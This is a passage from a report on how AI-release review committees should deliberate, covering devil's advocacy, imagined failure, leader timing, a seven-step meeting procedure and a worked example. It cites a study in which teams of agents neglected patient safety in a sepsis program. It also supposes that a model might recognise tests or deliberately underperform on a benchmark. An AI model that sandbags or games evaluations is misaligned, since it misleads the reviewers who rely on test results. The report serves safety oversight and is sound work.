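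These experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions, not the accuracy of group decisions. Other studies have found that devil's advocacy improves decisions compared with ordinary discussion, though Greitemeyer and colleagues note that members in those studies usually all had the same information. Devil's advocacy also has drawbacks. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro report that groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make a plan than groups that used dialectical inquiry, another form of staged debate. An experiment cited by Nicholson and colleagues found more personal friction. A company could still assign someone to argue against a reassuring test when nobody doubts it, but should not assume that this replaces a reviewer who has real doubts.

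Groups can also create doubt by imagining that their decision has already failed. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to suppose that the candidate they had just chosen had performed badly for a year, and to explain why. In their second study, 10 of 33 groups that had chosen the wrong candidate then switched to the right one. None of the 26 control groups, which did a word task instead, made that switch.

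In the first study, which had no control groups, 11 of the 25 groups that started with the wrong candidate switched to the right one, but 18 of the 31 that started with the right one abandoned it. The number of correct groups fell from 31 to 24. Imagining failure seems to weaken whatever the group currently believes, right or wrong. A committee that tries the exercise should therefore imagine both a release that does severe harm and a long delay for a model that turns out to be safe. Nobody seems to have tested this two-sided version.

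### Leaders who wait

Many companies advise leaders to speak last. There is good evidence that leaders sway groups, but less about whether it matters when they speak. Richey and Brosnan (2011), in *Social Network Hierarchy and Rational Group Decision Making*, gave 176 students the puzzle about Linda the bank teller, then had them discuss it in groups of five. Some groups had an appointed leader who explained their own answer to the others. The share of correct answers rose by 52 percentage points when the leader had been right before the discussion, by 18 points when the leader had been wrong, and by 34 points when there was no leader.

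Only a quarter of the students had been right beforehand. If the experimenters had picked leaders at random, the average gain would have been about

$$0.25\times 52 + 0.75\times 18 = 26.5$$

points, less than without a leader. To match the leaderless groups, leaders would have had to be right about 47% of the time. A company may do better than that by choosing a capable chair, but the chair's mistakes will still spread.

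*Testing the groupthink model* reports that groups discussed fewer facts and decided faster when their leaders promoted a preferred solution, although the experiment only partly supported its hypothesis about such leaders. *The Effects of Timing of Leaders' Opinions on Problem-Solving Groups* (Anderson and Balzer, 1991) directly tested the effect of when leaders give their opinions, but its 19 teams of university residence staff were too few to settle the question.

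A chair is still useful, because someone needs to make sure that a lone dissenter gets a hearing. *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* cites research in which minority opinions had little influence in groups without a leader. Hiltz, Johnson and Turoff (1991), in *Group Decision Support*, found that groups of professionals and managers agreed more when they elected a discussion leader. But a committee can agree on the wrong answer, so the chair shouldn't seek agreement for its own sake.

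### A safety lead for AI agents

A related problem in teams of AI agents is that each agent does its part and none takes care of the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

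With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points less of the cases than the single agents' programs. With the older Opus 4.1, the gap was about five points. But on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent or tests on a different task.

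Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only sometimes. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements.

Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but they explained the difference less well in the news task.

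The idea that people feel less responsible in a group comes from psychology, including a 1968 study of bystanders in emergencies by John Darley and Bibb Latané, so a human committee could plausibly benefit from a safety lead too. But the agents in these tests were building programs rather than judging evidence, and a "safer" program made a different trade-off, not a more accurate estimate. The agents in a team also ran on the same model, so they probably shared more blind spots than human colleagues do, and mutual criticism may work better among people. For now, the case for a human safety lead is only an inference, while a company that uses teams of Claude agents to run evaluations has direct evidence for naming one.

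### A meeting in seven steps

The table combines the more promising methods into one procedure. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for individual steps varies.

| Step | What the committee does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each member privately writes down a probability of danger, with reasons | Tested on groups, as part of Delphi and IDEA |
| 2 | The chair lists the findings and who holds each one | Tested on groups, in the form of expert roles |
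| 3 | Members present findings that only they hold, before anyone reveals a probability | Facts before preferences: tested on groups. Private facts first: inferred |
| 4 | One member leads a search for flaws common to several tests | Inferred |
| 5 | Everyone privately writes a second estimate | Tested on groups, as part of Delphi and IDEA |
| 6 | Everyone votes at the same time | Supported by field records from the FDA |
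| 7 | The company keeps the estimates, reasons and votes, and scores what it can | Inferred |

The first step could make the group's judgment worse. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups that learned about the options together solved a hidden profile more often than groups whose members had already formed and stated a preference. But reviewers who have read a Capabilities Report will have opinions anyway, and without a first estimate the company can't tell whether the meeting improved their judgment. The chair can reduce the risk by asking for a probability instead of a recommendation and by keeping the numbers sealed until step 5.

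The written reasons also solve a practical problem with the second step. Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that hardly anyone knows before a real meeting which information members have in common. A chair who compares the reasons can see, for example, that everyone cites the benchmark but only one person mentions a conversation with a biologist. The chair should also ask the staff who ran the tests what they left out of the report, since reviewers can't list a finding they were never given.

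Some findings, such as details of how a model helped with a weapon, are too dangerous to circulate. The list can still record that the finding exists, who has seen it and how strong they think it is. At least two members with clearance should read the original, so that one can correct the other. In the earlier example, the risk of a misreport cut a finding's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2.8. A second reader who lowered that risk from 10% to 1% would raise the ratio to about 3.9. This recommendation is an inference from how groups correct errors about shared facts.

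In step 4, the committee asks what single fault could have made several reassuring results wrong. Suppose a model passes three tests, and each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. If the odds of danger were 1:4 before testing, three independent passes would reduce the probability of danger to 3%. If the model recognised all three as tests and would therefore have passed or failed them together, they would count as only one pass, and the probability would be 11%. The member who leads this search could serve as the committee's safety lead, with the power to request another kind of test.

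Members may also distort their estimates to get the result they want. If Ana thinks the danger is 20% but writes 90% to block a release, the mean of the three members' estimates rises from 20% to 43%, while the median rises only from 20% to 25%. Using the median makes exaggeration less effective, but it would also limit Ana's influence if she were honestly alarmed by something the others had missed. It is better to require members to support any large difference between their estimates with a finding, which colleagues can check. Toma and Butera note in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that group members often have competitive incentives, and that these could also affect which findings members share. A company should therefore avoid rewarding reviewers for getting their way.

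Scoring gives reviewers a reason to be honest only on questions whose answers become known, so the committee should also predict things it will find out soon, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within 30 days. These scores can also show which reviewers are good at judging which kinds of question. *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) reports an experiment in which accurate feedback on performance improved people's ability to identify experts.

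The record should include the original list of findings, since a summary written afterwards may leave out the most important ones. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* cites research in which groups' written summaries favoured facts that were widely known before the discussion. A word-for-word transcript may do more harm than good because it could discourage junior reviewers from voicing half-formed doubts, as publishing transcripts seems to have done at the Federal Reserve.

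This procedure takes time, though probably less than critics fear. Disagreement added 11 minutes to the discussions about the airline pilot, while OpenAI spent almost four weeks on Astra. Preparation will take longer than the meeting, but members can do much of it while tests are still running. The procedure is too slow for emergencies, so in those cases the company should pause first and let the committee decide whether to resume.

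### Ana, Ben and Carla try it

In the example from the start of the report, the committee should release the model only if the probability of danger is below 33%. On their sealed sheets, Ana writes 20%, Ben 14% and Carla 25%. All three would release it, and the mean is about 20%.

The list shows that all three know about the benchmark and that each also knows of one worrying finding that the others don't. Nobody has changed their estimate yet. The chair then asks everyone to make an estimate from the benchmark alone and update it after each private finding.

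| After hearing | Odds of danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 1:12 | 8% |
| Ana's transcript (ratio 3) | 3:12 | 20% |
| Ben's missed requests (ratio 2) | 6:12 | 33% |
| Carla's biologist (ratio 4) | 24:12 | 67% |

The estimate therefore moves from 20% to 67% during step 3, when the members present their private findings. The order of the findings doesn't affect the final answer, but if time had run out before Carla spoke, the committee would have stopped at the cut-off.

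The search for common flaws could still change the estimate. If Ana's and Carla's findings overlapped, as in the earlier variation, the probability would be 40%. If the model had recognised the benchmark as a test and deliberately underperformed, the low score might be worthless, and the other findings would raise the probability to 86%. In either case, the committee should not release the model yet.

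Suppose the members find no such flaws, but Ben's second estimate is 35%. That implies he gives the biologist's report a ratio of only about 1.1, so the chair can ask him what he doubts about the report instead of reopening the whole case. If all the second estimates stay above 33%, all three members should vote against release or for more testing.

### Who should be on the committee

About five members is a reasonable size for a committee. Blinder and Morgan found that groups of eight did hardly better than groups of four in their economic game. In theory, if members' errors correlate at 0.3, five members are equivalent to about 2.3 independent reviewers and ten to about 2.7. Doubling the committee therefore adds less than half of an independent reviewer, but twice as many people need time to speak.

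At least one or two members should come from outside the company. They are more likely to make different errors from insiders, but colleagues may share less information with people they don't know. In *Group Composition and Decision Making*, groups of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. When each member had private clues, the best groups were three acquaintances, or two acquaintances and a stranger. The experiment suggests a committee can benefit from an outsider without losing the advantages of familiarity. It may also help to give outside members a regular place on the committee so that they get to know their colleagues, but this is an inference from the result.

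A company should also look for disagreement. If all the sealed estimates are close to 5%, the chair could invite a qualified person who actually believes the danger is higher. If everyone is alarmed, the chair should likewise look for someone who believes it is lower, since the goal is to examine the evidence, not to make release harder. Tests on groups support including real disagreement, but nobody has tested this way of finding it.

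The people who want to release a model should not choose who reviews it. The board, or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, could appoint members for a single fixed term, so that members wouldn't need to please anyone to be reappointed. This is only an inference. Single terms would also force experienced members to leave, though staggering the terms would preserve some of that experience.

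In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians hypothetical cases. Like students, the physicians discussed shared information more than private information and brought it up earlier. Expert reviewers will therefore probably need a list of private findings as much as students do. They may need less help interpreting each finding, although safety reviewers get far less feedback on their judgments than physicians do.

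### Who should decide

Giving every member a permanent veto could encourage them to withhold findings or vote strategically. A more limited power would let any member delay a release for one specific test, with a deadline. This resembles the mistrial in Coughlan's defence of unanimity, but applying it to safety reviews is an inference. If each of five members independently asked for an unnecessary delay on 5% of safe models, about 23% of safe models would face at least one. The company could limit these delays by requiring the member to say which result would change their vote.

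Outside reviewers should report before the decision. The FDA's advisory committees normally do, and the agency usually follows their votes. This record gives the practice some support but doesn't prove that it leads to better decisions. If a release can't wait for a full external review, outsiders could first examine the two or three findings that matter most and review the rest later.

One accountable person should make the final decision when the remaining disagreement is about how much risk to accept, because one person can apply the same cut-off to every model. In the experiment by Baillon and colleagues, discussion did little to make such judgments more consistent, and voting sometimes made them less consistent. The board should set the cut-off in advance, and the committee should estimate the probability of danger, where its members' separate knowledge is useful. This division of roles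 is an inference from those results.

The procedure works only if the decision-maker understands the evidence. *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* suggests that groups perform worse when members know that the person with power is not the expert. The decision-maker should therefore read the list of findings and question the reviewers, but not chair the meeting or reveal a preference beforehand.

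Having a single decision-maker also makes it harder for people to assume that someone else is responsible. But reviewers may take less care if they think the chief executive will decide anyway, so each should sign their own estimate. If the chief executive wants to release a model that the committee puts above the cut-off, the board should receive the estimates, the findings and the chief executive's reasons, and approve or reject the exception before release.
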